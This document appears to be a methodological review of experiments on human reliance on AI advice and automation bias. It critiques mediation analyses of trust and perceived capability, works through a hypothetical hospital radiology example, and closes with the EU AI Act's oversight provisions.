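Questionnaires average the answers to several statements, which reduces the effect of one careless answer, but people may not distinguish between the concepts that researchers want to separate. In *User Reliance on AI Support for Collaborative Partner Selection* (Matej Hrkalovic, Dudzik and colleagues, 2026), 397 people in the UK rated an AI on one scale for trust, with statements such as "The AI agent gives good advice", and another for how intelligent it seemed. The two scores correlated at .92 in one task and .94 in the other, so participants barely distinguished between the two. The researchers dropped trust from their analysis.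 A hospital that used these scales would struggle to tell radiologists who trust the AI from those who only think it capable.

Perceived intelligence also differs somewhat from perceived capability. A radiologist may consider the AI very intelligent and still expect it to mistake old scars for nodules. A paid forecast of the AI's accuracy is a closer measure of perceived capability, and the hospital can compare the forecast with the AI's record. But someone has to establish the correct readings first, and the radiologist has to be comfortable with percentages. None of the mediation analyses discussed below used paid forecasts.

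### How beliefs about accuracy form

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tracked people's beliefs about an AI from one answer to the next. They had 240 Americans use one simulated assistant for three tasks in random order. The assistant was right on 30% of questions about grammar, 60% about travel plans and 90% about pictures. On each question, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time.

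The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule. Suppose a participant thinks the AI is right 70% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen 10 answers, 7 of them correct. If the AI now gets one wrong, her estimate should fall to 7 out of 11, or 64%. To measure how firmly participants held their beliefs, the researchers asked them at the start of each task what their estimate would be if the next answer was right, and if it was wrong. On average, participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule implies. The participant in the example would lower hers to about 67%.

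Such slow learning is a problem for experiments that use practice to set people's opinions of an AI. Suppose a radiologist first estimates that the AI is right 60% of the time, again as firmly as if she had seen 10 cases, and then sees it read 40 of 50 practice scans correctly. By Bayes' rule, her estimate should rise to 46/60, or 77%. If it rises only half as far, it reaches about 68%, well short of the AI's real 80%. Each task in the experiment had only 10 questions, so it is uncertain whether people would still learn this slowly over 50.

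Participants also carried beliefs from one task to the next. Someone who finished a task with an estimate 10 points higher than another participant's began the next task about 3 points higher. Once the researchers accounted for these beliefs, the AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task made no further difference. Without that adjustment, people who had just used the AI on a task it did well expected more of it on the next one. Task order was random, so this is good evidence that experience on one task changes expectations on another, although the tasks differed in more than the AI's accuracy. Radiologists may likewise judge an AI assistant's scan readings partly by how well it drafts their letters.

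These beliefs predicted whether people handed a question over to the AI. When Biswas and colleagues included both belief and self-confidence in their model, an estimate 10 points higher went with 21% higher odds of letting the AI answer, and self-confidence 10 points higher went with 14% lower odds. For someone who would otherwise hand over half the time, that corresponds to a 55% chance of handing over with the higher estimate and 46% with the higher self-confidence. Participants chose before they saw the AI's answer, so a persuasive answer couldn't have swayed them, and they reported each belief before the choice it predicted. But the researchers didn't assign the beliefs, so a trait such as deference could explain both belief and choice. A radiologist's opinion of her own skill can clearly affect reliance, but the mediation analyses below don't include it.

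### Does asking about the AI change behaviour?

Matej Hrkalovic and colleagues had participants rate the AI after seeing its advice but before making a final decision. That order is right for testing a mediator, but giving a rating first may have led some people to make decisions consistent with it. In the three-task experiment, participants answered four questions about the AI and themselves after each of 30 trials, which probably kept their opinion of the AI unusually fresh in their minds.

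In the protocol described earlier, a random fifth of participants skip the forecast questions for this reason, but the questions could still bias a mediation analysis even if both groups follow the AI equally often on average. Suppose that without the questions, radiologists who think well of the AI follow it 60% of the time and those who think poorly of it follow it 40% of the time. Suppose also that answering the questions makes them act more consistently with their opinions, so the figures become 65% and 35%. If half the radiologists think well of the AI, the average is 50% either way, but the gap between the two halves grows from 20 points to 30. A mediation analysis depends on that gap, so it would overstate the influence of opinion by half.

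A better check would be to collect everyone's forecasts a few weeks before the session, then repeat the questions during the session for half of the participants, chosen at random. The researchers could then see whether the earlier forecasts predict behaviour more strongly among the people who answered again.

### Richer advice and a more intelligent-looking AI

Participants in the partner-selection study decided what kind of partner they wanted for two joint tasks. Trustworthiness mattered most when they exchanged money with the partner, and competence mattered most when they solved abstract puzzles together. Each participant gave weights from 0 to 100 to four traits, including those two, then saw the AI's advice and could change the weights. The AI recommended weights to one group, recommended and explained them to another, and gave a third only background information hinting at which traits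 mattered, which the researchers call a knowledge nudge. They treat the three versions as steps from less information to more.

Richer support made the AI seem more intelligent. On a seven-point scale, its average rating was 5.19 with bare recommendations, 5.61 with explanations and 5.84 with nudges. People who rated it higher were more likely to rely on it. The estimated indirect effect through perceived intelligence was 0.11 standard deviations in both tasks, and unlikely to be due to chance in either. The total effect of richer support was 0.19 in the puzzle task but only 0.06 in the money task, where it could easily be due to chance.

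The total effect in the puzzle task may be partly an artefact of how the researchers counted reliance. In the groups that saw recommended weights, participants counted as relying on the AI if they made some change and their final weights were close enough to the recommended ones. Someone whose weights were already close could therefore count after changing one by a point or two. The nudges contained no numbers, so in that group the researchers checked whether participants had ranked most of the traits as the AI hinted. By these measures, 27% relied on bare recommendations, 33% on explained ones and 44% on nudges, so the largest increase coincided with the change in counting method.

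The original model also fitted the data poorly, and the fit became good after the researchers removed participants' sense of autonomy, which the type of support hadn't detectably affected. But people who felt freer to decide for themselves had relied on the AI more in the puzzle task, and they may also have had a higher opinion of it. If so, removing autonomy would make perceived intelligence look more influential than it is. One of the printed figures is probably wrong too. The paper gives 0.25 both for the link from support to perceived intelligence and for the link from perceived intelligence to reliance in the money task. Multiplying these gives about 0.06, not the printed 0.11.

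### When the advice is wrong

A higher opinion of an AI can do harm only when its advice is bad, a case that *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) examined separately. The researchers asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's, and could then switch. About half of them also saw which features of the car had pushed the AI towards its answer. The researchers altered some of the data to reduce the AI's accuracy from 98% to 50%. On average, over the 12 tasks, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one once, and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 0.6 times.

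After the last car, participants rated how transparent the AI was, how competent it was at estimating prices, and how responsible it was for the outcome. The competence statements are closer to perceived capability than the partner-selection study's intelligence scale. People who found the AI more transparent rated it as more competent and more responsible, and both ratings were associated with more harmful switches, meaning switches to wrong answers. The estimated indirect effects of transparency on harmful switches were 0.21 through competence and 0.22 through responsibility. Once the model accounted for both ratings, transparency was associated with fewer harmful switches (direct effect −0.26). The researchers found no such pattern for helpful switches.

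Feeling less responsible for the outcome could make people rely more on an AI without changing how capable they think it is. A radiologist who feels that a missed nodule would be the AI's failure rather than hers has less reason to look twice, even if she doesn't think the AI is any more accurate. Publishing the AI's error rate wouldn't do much to change that, but reminding her that she signs the report might.

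The outcome is the number of harmful switches, which are possible only when a participant's first answer is right and the AI's is wrong. A participant who knew a lot about cars therefore had more chances to make one than a participant who guessed. RSR would account for this by dividing by the number of chances, but with only 12 cars, each person's figure would be very rough.

### Routes that cancel out

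Competitive mediation occurs when the direct and indirect effects of a treatment have opposite signs. Two indirect effects can also oppose each other. In either case, the total effect may be close to zero even though the separate effects are substantial.

The money task in the partner-selection study may be an example. Richer support made the AI look more socially capable as well as more intelligent, and people who thought it socially capable relied on it less. The indirect effect was −0.07 through perceived social capability and 0.11 through perceived intelligence, for a total of 0.04. Matej Hrkalovic and colleagues suggest that a sociable AI seems too much like a person, so people are less willing to defer to it. If they are right, a designer who saw only the total effect would abandon the explanations as useless, even though a version with a less human manner might have increased reliance.

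Opposed routes can also appear in an analysis when neither exists. Suppose a hospital adds explanations to the AI's readings for a random half of its radiologists. The explanations raise every forecast of the AI's accuracy by 5 points but change nobody's behaviour. As in the earlier example of deference, some radiologists are deferential by temperament, and those whose forecasts are 10 points higher for this reason follow the AI 8 points more often. The usual regressions then give

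indirect effect = 5 × 0.8 = 4 points

direct effect = 0 − 4 = −4 points

The regression compares radiologists who make the same forecast with and without explanations. Someone who needed the explanations to reach a forecast of 75% is less deferential than someone who reached it without them, so she follows the AI less often. A researcher could therefore wrongly report that explanations encourage reliance by improving people's opinion of the AI and discourage it by making them think harder.

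The result for wrong advice could have arisen similarly. The direct effect is that of perceived transparency, which participants rated and researchers did not assign. People who rated the AI as more transparent made harmful switches slightly more often (r = .14). This relationship becomes negative only when the model controls for ratings of competence and responsibility. Someone who finds the AI's workings perfectly clear but rates it no more competent than other participants do is probably critical by nature, and may reject bad advice for that reason.

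The randomly assigned explanations made the AI seem more transparent, but receiving them correlated only .11 with making harmful switches and .10 with the competence rating. In a sample of 200, correlations that small could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that adding explanations made people accept more bad advice or think the AI more competent.

A fairly weak unmeasured influence could also account for the link between competence ratings and harmful switches. Matschak and colleagues checked that their results didn't depend on the shape of the outcome's distribution, and compared their model with two others, but neither check addresses this possibility. A rough calculation from their published correlations gives a critical ρ of about 0.17, which means that a trait such as deference would cancel the link if it accounted for about 17% of the unexplained variation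 in both the ratings and the switches. The equivalent figure in the radiologists' experiment was 40%.

### When style changes nothing

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found no evidence that an AI's style had its effect through trust. The researchers told 407 people in the UK about a fictional city that planned a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and participants approved or rejected the budget. They then talked to an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated, and decided again. The assistant gave everyone the same arguments, but the researchers varied whether it added praise and emojis, and whether it explained things through the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

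With each assistant, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget later rejected it. Neither warmth nor personal framing detectably changed these decisions or people's trust in the assistant. The estimated indirect effects through trust were −0.01 and −0.03 standard deviations, and the intervals for both included zero.

The style was randomly assigned, so the estimate of its effect on trust is fair. If the style didn't change trust, trust couldn't have carried its effect on decisions. This conclusion is better supported than the positive findings. But participants rated their trust after deciding, and their decisions could have affected the ratings enough to hide an earlier difference between the groups.

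The result also applies only to these two features of style. People who considered the assistant more competent were more likely to reject the budget, so a design that changed how competent it seemed might still have affected decisions. The experiment cannot show how much of the switching depended on an AI being involved, because nobody read the same arguments without one.

The participants who said they knew most about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to side with it. Yazan and colleagues suggest that they may have overrated their ability to judge its arguments, or followed it strategically without thinking highly of it. Radiologists may also follow an argument because it seems right to them, even if they think poorly of the AI that supplied it.

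Higher trust in the assistant's competence was associated with a larger loss of confidence in the experts, while higher emotional trust was associated with a smaller loss. The two associations were almost equal in size. But the two kinds of trust were strongly correlated (r = .77), so this contrast comes from comparing people who were alike on one and different on the other, and it could be misleading for the same reason as the transparency result.

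### Agreement that researchers call trust

Some experiments infer a change in perceived capability from behaviour alone. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people act as hiring managers. Participants studied 10 past decisions, then judged 40 candidates, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation, earning 7.5 cents for each correct answer. For the first 20 candidates, both they and the AI saw ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which mattered more than either education or experience, and the researchers told them the AI didn't have it.

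A random third of participants saw only the recommendation, a third saw a short version of the AI's reasoning, and a third saw a long version.

| | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, person knows more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from knowing more | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

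When participants knew something the AI didn't, seeing its reasoning raised their agreement with it by about 4 points, which is very unlikely to be chance. Seeing the reasoning also reduced how much the extra information improved their accuracy, partly because it had already made them slightly more accurate when they and the AI had the same information. Still, participants agreed with the AI more in a situation where they had good grounds to overrule it more often.

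Chen and colleagues describe this as increased trust, and suggest that the reasoning biased people's judgement of the AI's ability. But they measured agreement and didn't test whether any belief mediated the effect. Participants may have thought better of the AI in general, or they may have found its argument for a particular candidate convincing without thinking the AI especially capable. Or the argument may have drawn their attention to education and experience, so they gave personality fit less weight.

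An experiment could test whether seeing the AI's reasoning improves people's opinion of the AI or only persuades them case by case, by showing the reasoning on a random half of the cases. If it improves their opinion, they should agree with the AI more often than people who never see any reasoning, even on cases where they see only a recommendation. If it only persuades them case by case, agreement should rise only where the reasoning appears. Asking participants to forecast the AI's accuracy would also help. In the hiring game, the researchers already know every correct answer, so they could easily pay participants for accurate forecasts.

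### What the designs allow

The table puts the same questions to all four studies of AI design.

| | Did researchers randomise the mediator? | When did they measure it? | Which rival mediators did they include? | Did they test sensitivity to hidden influences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matej Hrkalovic and colleagues | No | After the advice, before the final choice | Social capability; autonomy, later removed | None reported |
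| Matschak and colleagues | No | After all 12 choices | Responsibility | No, only the distribution and the model's structure |
| Yazan and colleagues | No | After the final choice | Two kinds of trust | No, only answer length and readability |
| Chen and colleagues | No | They didn't | None | Doesn't apply |

Sequential ignorability is doubtful in all three mediation analyses because people's opinions of the AI were not randomly assigned. The partner-selection study has the best timing and most directly supports the idea that design affects reliance through perceived capability, but its measure of reliance is the least convincing. The other two studies have the same timing weakness as the experiment on AI that sometimes stays silent.

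The evidence is good enough for a hospital to expect that explanations or displayed reasoning can improve people's opinion of the AI, and that displayed reasoning can increase agreement even when a radiologist has information the AI lacks. If the hospital introduced such features in the same month as the box, it couldn't attribute the rise in agreement to the box. It would also have no reliable figure for how much of the rise came from a better opinion of the AI.

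### Telling people how well tested the AI is

Researchers can get closer to a causal answer by changing what people hear about an AI's quality while keeping its advice the same. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) did this in a study of national security decisions. It asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from either a human analyst or an AI, and varied how well tested the aid was said to be. Participants could change their answers after seeing the aid's suggestion. The description of the aid's competence, the difficulty of the task and participants' background knowledge of AI all affected how they used the aid.

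To test whether perceived capability affects reliance, randomly assigning descriptions of the AI's capability gives better evidence than a questionnaire, because deferential people are equally likely to get each description. But a description doesn't determine what people believe, so the researcher also needs participants' forecasts of the AI's performance to measure how much the description changed their beliefs.

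Calling an AI "well tested" can also affect a radiologist's fear of blame, as well as her expectations of its accuracy. If she follows the AI into a mistake, she can easily defend herself by citing the testing, but overriding it is hard to justify. The description could therefore lower her threshold for following the AI's marks, as a compliance rule would. Having radiologists make private decisions on archived scans would again help to separate fear of blame from a better opinion of the AI.

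## What can these tests show about automation bias?

A radiologist who follows the AI more often after the box appears may be no more biased than before. Extra agreement is a sign of automation bias only if the evidence didn't justify it. The experiments described so far can help explain why people follow advice. To find out whether people follow it too readily, researchers also need to include some wrong advice, give people evidence against it that they could use, and set a benchmark for how much weight the advice deserved.

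### How much weight the advice deserves

Nobody can follow advice too often if all of it is right, so the experiment on an AI that sometimes stayed silent couldn't reveal bias. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that people who follow wrong advice show automation bias only if they had access to evidence that contradicted the AI. A pilot who obeys a false instruction while her instruments contradict it may be biased, but not if no instrument could have warned her. They count evidence as accessible if someone with the expertise the job requires could recognise the contradiction by paying full attention. Evidence that takes unreasonable effort to reach doesn't count, so a radiologist with ten seconds per scan could make many commission errors without being biased.

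The benchmark is harder to supply. Suppose a radiologist's own reading suggests a 30% chance of cancer, and the AI marks the scan. If the AI is right 80% of the time, on healthy and sick patients alike, and its errors are unrelated to hers, Bayes' rule gives

odds of cancer after the mark = odds before the mark × 0.80 / 0.20

Her odds that the patient is ill rise from 0.43 (30/70) to 1.71, a 63% chance. She orders a follow-up, and the patient turns out to be healthy. She has made a commission error even though she gave the AI's advice the correct weight.

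Suppose that after seeing the mark she puts the chance at 85%. Her odds have risen about 13-fold, which would be correct only if the AI were right 93% of the time. Her paid forecast of the AI's accuracy can help show why she went too far. If she forecasts 93%, she overrates the AI. If she forecasts 80%, she knows how good the AI is but still defers to it too much, so perceived capability can't explain her error.

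A penalty can change a radiologist's decision without changing how she weighs the evidence. If she puts the chance of cancer at 40%, and orders a follow-up only because the hospital investigates missed marks, she may have weighed the evidence correctly. Jovchevski and colleagues don't count such cases as automation bias. They cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools were particularly reliable, but preferred to use them because doing so reduced the risks to themselves. They also describe doctors who want to depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a decision-support system for prescribing, but risk being seen as overprescribers or even losing their licence if they do. Jovchevski and colleagues add that such incentives can make people less critical over time, so a penalty could eventually lead to automation bias.

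### Too much trust or too little checking

Jovchevski and colleagues find two main explanations of automation bias in earlier research. The overtrust explanation is that people trust a machine more than its performance warrants, often because they overestimate its capability. The cognitive-heuristic explanation is that people use the machine's output to save themselves the effort of looking for evidence, which they can do without holding any special belief about its abilities.

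The two accounts fit different kinds of mistake. A radiologist shows what Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias if she accepts the AI's mark without opening the patient's earlier scan, which would have shown the same harmless shadow. The bias is strong if she opens the earlier scan, sees the shadow and still accepts the mark because the AI made it.

If overtrust causes automation bias, a rule that makes people follow more wrong advice should work by raising their forecasts of the AI's accuracy above its real record, and showing them that record should undo much of the effect. If people are taking a shortcut, the rule may not change their forecasts, but it should make them check less. Radiologists, for example, might spend less time looking at a scan or be less likely to open earlier ones. In that case, making the evidence easier to see should help more than publishing error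 rates.

Both accounts may be right about different tasks. In early experiments by Skitka and her colleagues, people who thought computers made better decisions were much more likely to obey a computer that contradicted easily available information. In their 2000 study, the link between such beliefs and commission errors was fairly weak. They attributed this to the information being harder to get, which they argued makes vigilance and effort matter far more than beliefs. A hospital might therefore find that perceived capability explains why radiologists defer to the AI about a clearly visible shadow, but not why they fail to open last year's scan.

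The accounts also overlap, because overtrust can itself reduce checking. If forecasts rise and checking falls, the hospital can't tell from those two facts alone whether people checked less because they thought more highly of the AI.

A mediation analysis can miss overtrust because it explains only the change that the rule causes. Suppose radiologists with and without the box all forecast 95% accuracy for an AI that is right 80% of the time. The indirect effect through perceived capability is zero, even though both groups overrate the AI. An indirect effect can also exist without bias. In the hospital group's experiment, the rule raised the average forecast from 70% to 75%. If the AI is right on 80% of scans, the 4-point increase in following that passed through perceived capability came from radiologists correcting an underestimate.

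Strong bias is particularly hard to demonstrate, because someone who abandons a correct answer may have had little confidence in it. A radiologist who is right on only 55% of the scans that puzzle her does well to follow an AI that is right on 80% of them. Jovchevski and colleagues reject this objection. They imagine a loan officer who tentatively judges that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy, then defers to an AI that rates the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the AI's data include too few gig workers. They argue that if the decision proves wrong, it was biased, however unsure the officer felt.

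The example is convincing, but mainly because the officer knew of a reason to give this AI less weight for this applicant. Jovchevski and colleagues go further and say that self-confidence plays no role in determining whether trust is well calibrated, which seems too strong. A benchmark has to compare the AI's accuracy with the person's own, and a person's confidence may be the best evidence she has of how accurate she is on the case in front of her.

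They also cite a 2024 trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which participants first judged whether another player would cooperate. Among those who thought the other player was very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did after receiving AI-labeled advice to cooperate. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. This comparison separates deference to AI from a general willingness to take advice, but it doesn't show how much weight either adviser deserved.

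### Do beliefs about AI predict who follows wrong advice?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age who had attended university. The public sample came from the nine-country aircraft study in the previous section, and the cadets took the same test. The shape of the wings and tail showed whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and the advice was right or wrong at random. To measure automation bias, the researchers used only the easier trials, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

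Cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of their easier trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%, but these percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers' model predicts 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. People's beliefs about AI didn't detectably predict whether they followed wrong advice. Cadets and the public also trusted AI almost equally, averaging 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

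This is only weak evidence against the overtrust account. The belief score combined responses to seven statements about AI in general, such as whether it is exciting or sinister, and participants answered after the task. The groups did differ on whether AI is more accurate than humans, with more of the public agreeing than disagreeing and the reverse among cadets. The estimate is also imprecise. A one-unit rise in the belief score used in the statistical model could plausibly have done anything from lowering the odds of following wrong advice by 14% to raising them by 35%.

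The same experiment offers better evidence that perceived capability matters, at least to cadets. The researchers randomly described each adviser, human or AI, as either extensively tested or still being tested. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials with a tested adviser and 4.6% with one still being tested. For the public, the description made almost no difference (11.7% and 11.4%).

It is also unclear how much of the public's behaviour was bias. In practice rounds with no time limit, members of the public classified only 52% of the aircraft correctly, about the same as guessing, while cadets classified 77% correctly. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice, and may not have learned to use the evidence that would have contradicted it. The gap between the groups remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but that adjustment can't show how much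 weight a guesser should have given the AI.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' lower rate, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The groups differed in other ways too. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the public came from nine countries.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the easier trials with an AI. Only about half of the AI's recommendations were correct, so this would mean that people rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. But the count probably includes people who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change.

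*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that fits the overtrust account better. The researchers asked 295 people to tell 40 real faces from 40 synthetic ones, with guidance that supposedly came from humans or from an AI and was right only half the time. Among people with AI guidance, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling the faces apart. The guidance was no better than a coin toss, so judged by its accuracy, anyone it influenced gave it too much weight. But the researchers measured attitudes rather than assigning them, so people who like AI may already have been worse at recognising synthetic faces.

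### When deferring is a good bet

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave each of 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

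The physicians treated the AI's answer very differently when they thought at least one passage supported it. The table covers the 219 decisions in which either the physician's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both.

| | A passage seemed to support the AI | No passage seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physician adopted the AI's correct answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
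| Physician kept her own correct answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| Physician's final answer was right | 101 of 144 (70%) | 40 of 75 (53%) |
| Final answer if she had always followed the AI | 121 of 144 right (84%) | 50 of 75 right (67%) |

The physicians gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when a passage seemed to support a wrong one. Chanda and colleagues call this a safety risk, and it would be one with real patients, but it isn't clearly automation bias. According to the last row, a physician with no other way of telling who was right would have done best to follow the AI every time, although her RSR would then have been zero. By that benchmark, the physicians gave the AI too little weight overall.

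The physicians could also have checked the answers against the passages in front of them, none of which could have established a wrong answer. Some may have failed to use this evidence, accepting a passage because it was about the right disease without noticing that it didn't settle the question. To establish that this happened, researchers would need to know how confident the physicians were in their first answers, which Chanda and colleagues don't report.

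The tests would also need to vary whether answers come with citations. Every physician saw passages with every answer, so the table can only compare cases in which the passages seemed supportive with cases in which they didn't. A physician who was already inclined to switch may have been more likely to see the passages as supportive. The results for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions.

A passage, like displayed reasoning, can convince a physician that the AI is right about one rash without changing her opinion of its overall accuracy. A mediation analysis that measured only that opinion would count the passage's influence as a direct effect.

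Confidence scores similarly affect how people treat a single recommendation. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people solved logic puzzles with an AI that displayed its confidence. Well-calibrated scores, which match how often the AI is right, improved accuracy by 20 percentage points. Miscalibrated scores improved it by 2 points, which could be due to chance. People were more likely to accept recommendations with high scores, including wrong ones, and miscalibrated low scores led them to reject some correct advice.

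If an AI with a score of 90% has usually been right, following it is sensible. If its designers display 90% beside answers that are right only half the time, people who believe the figure will make mistakes because the display is misleading. They would be biased if they kept believing the scores after seeing enough errors to know better, or if they could easily have checked the answer and didn't.

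When people give numerical estimates, researchers can calculate a benchmark. If the person's errors and the AI's are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate combination gives the advice a weight of

s_P² / (s_P² + s_A²)

where s_P is the standard deviation of the person's errors and s_A that of the AI's. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. It rises to 0.8 if the AI's errors are half as large as the person's, and falls to 0.2 if they are twice as large.

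Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's prediction. On average, the experts' second estimates were about halfway between their first estimates and the AI's. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, a tendency to stay too close to a number you have seen, and note that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice. But they also cite research that says moving about 50% is rational when the advice is sound and independent. Moving halfway is therefore evidence of bias only if the AI was less accurate than the experts on these images.

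Rosbach and colleagues measure automation bias more directly by counting harmful reversals. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so they checked whether experts' estimates of the tumour cell percentage fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side in agreement with the AI. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong alone switched to the correct side in agreement with the AI. On average, the AI still brought the estimates closer to the truth. There were 19 harmful reversals with a ten-second countdown and 19 without, but the estimates involved were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19 without it.

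Jovchevski and colleagues cite these reversals as an example of strong automation bias. But an expert may have forgotten an estimate she made two weeks earlier, so the experiment doesn't show that she set aside a judgement she still held. Some of the reversals might also have happened without the AI. An expert who estimates 27% might estimate 23% a fortnight later without any help, and if the AI also predicted less than 25%, the change would look like deference. A group that repeated the task without the AI would show how many reversals to expect from this ordinary variation.

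The same problem affects the average weight. The AI's prediction and an expert's second look both depend on what is in the image. Her second estimate could therefore be closer to the AI's than her first was, even if she ignored the AI.

### Which patterns point to bias

Suppose the hospital runs the full protocol described earlier, with some wrong advice on scans that radiologists could have read correctly, and also records how closely they look at each scan. Suppose too that the rule makes them accept more of the wrong advice. The table shows how the other results would help explain why. "In private" means that radiologists know before they open a scan that there is no box and that nobody will see their decision.

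| Forecasts of the AI's accuracy | Extra following in private | Checking under the rule | Likely explanation | Is it automation bias? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Disappears | No change | They are avoiding the cost of overriding | No |
| No change | Disappears | Falls | The rule leaves them little reason to check | They check too little, but because of the rule |
| No change | Persists | Falls | They use the AI's reading as a shortcut | Probably, in the weak form |
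| No change | Persists | No change | They feel obliged to comply, or give the AI more weight than their own forecasts justify | Only if their probability estimates are too close to the AI's |
| Rise above the AI's real accuracy | Persists | No change | Overtrust | Probably, in the strong form |
| Rise above the AI's real accuracy | Persists | Falls | Overtrust that also discourages checking | Probably |
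| Rise towards the AI's real accuracy | Persists | No change | They had underrated the AI | Not if they weigh its advice correctly |
| Rise | Disappears | No change | Their opinion improved, but the cost of overriding changed their behaviour | No |

Radiologists who stop checking because of the rule are the hardest to classify. They check too little for their patients' good, which fits part of the definition of automation bias. But they would start checking again if the hospital removed the box, and training on automation bias would not make the box less of a nuisance. The hospital should change the rule whether or not it calls the behaviour automation bias.

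More than one explanation can apply at once, and radiologists may follow the AI for different reasons. If half of them overrate the AI and the other half dislike typing, the averages will show a small rise in forecasts and an effect that partly disappears in private. Researchers can look for these groups by comparing each radiologist's change in forecasts with their change in behaviour after the rule ends.

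The direct effect left over from a mediation analysis is not evidence of automation bias, because it can have several causes. The 11-point direct effect in the hospital group's experiment would reflect automation bias only to the extent that participants used the AI as a shortcut.

That analysis also measures only how often radiologists follow the AI when they disagree with it, not whether the AI is right. The result would be the same 11 points if all the extra advice they adopted were correct. Researchers should therefore analyse right and wrong advice separately.

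If the rule also makes radiologists follow wrong advice more often, their probability estimates can help identify automation bias. For example, a radiologist's estimate after an AI mark might be 40% without the rule and 70% with it. If neither the AI's record nor the scan justifies the increase, she has given the AI too much weight.

### Problems the AI doesn't flag

The West Point experiment could reveal only commission errors. Participants who received no advice couldn't change their answers, so the researchers couldn't see what people overlook when an aid gives no warning. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment that measured both kinds of error as 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulation. On the simpler tasks, incorrect software advice increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no software advice, so a test of one kind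 of error is a poor guide to the size of the other.

A radiologist who misses a nodule that the AI left unmarked might have missed it without the AI too. To identify omission errors, researchers need other radiologists to read the same scans without the AI. If 20% of them miss a nodule, and 35% miss it when the AI leaves it unmarked, the AI's failure to mark it accounts for the difference of 15 percentage points.

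Researchers usually measure reliance by asking for a first reading before showing the AI's output, which can hide this difference. By the time a radiologist sees the output, she has already searched the whole scan. She can still change her mind about a nodule she found, but it's too late to skip the search if the AI found nothing. She could skip it in an ordinary reading room, where the AI's output may appear with the scan. An experiment on omission errors should therefore show the AI's output from the start to a random group of participants.

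To measure perceived capability, researchers also need to ask radiologists how many of the scans the AI marks will contain a nodule, and how many of the unmarked scans will. A radiologist could forecast the AI's overall accuracy perfectly and still have far too much faith in its marks. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans contain a nodule, and the AI marks 40 of those 50 and 95 of the 950 healthy scans. It is right on 895 scans, or 89.5%. But 95 of its 135 marks are wrong, or about 70%, while only 10 of the 865 unmarked scans contain a nodule, or about 1%.

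Unmarked scans with nodules are rare in this example, so a radiologist who reads 1,000 scans has only ten chances to make an omission error. Researchers could add more of these scans, but an unmarked scan would then be weaker evidence of health than it is in the clinic. Radiologists who noticed might search more carefully than usual, and the experiment would then underestimate how often omission errors happen in the clinic.

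### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias in its rules for high-risk AI systems. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, companies must supply these systems so that the people overseeing them can "remain aware" of a possible tendency to over-rely on the output, understand the system's limitations, and disregard or override the output. The article sets no limit on how often overseers may follow wrong advice.

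Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls on the companies that provide AI systems, although the organisations that use the systems choose the overseers. In the hospital example, the company that sells the AI might warn radiologists about automation bias, and the hospital might then add a box that discourages them from disagreeing with the AI. A warning addresses overtrust and careless checking, but it doesn't change the burden of overriding the AI.

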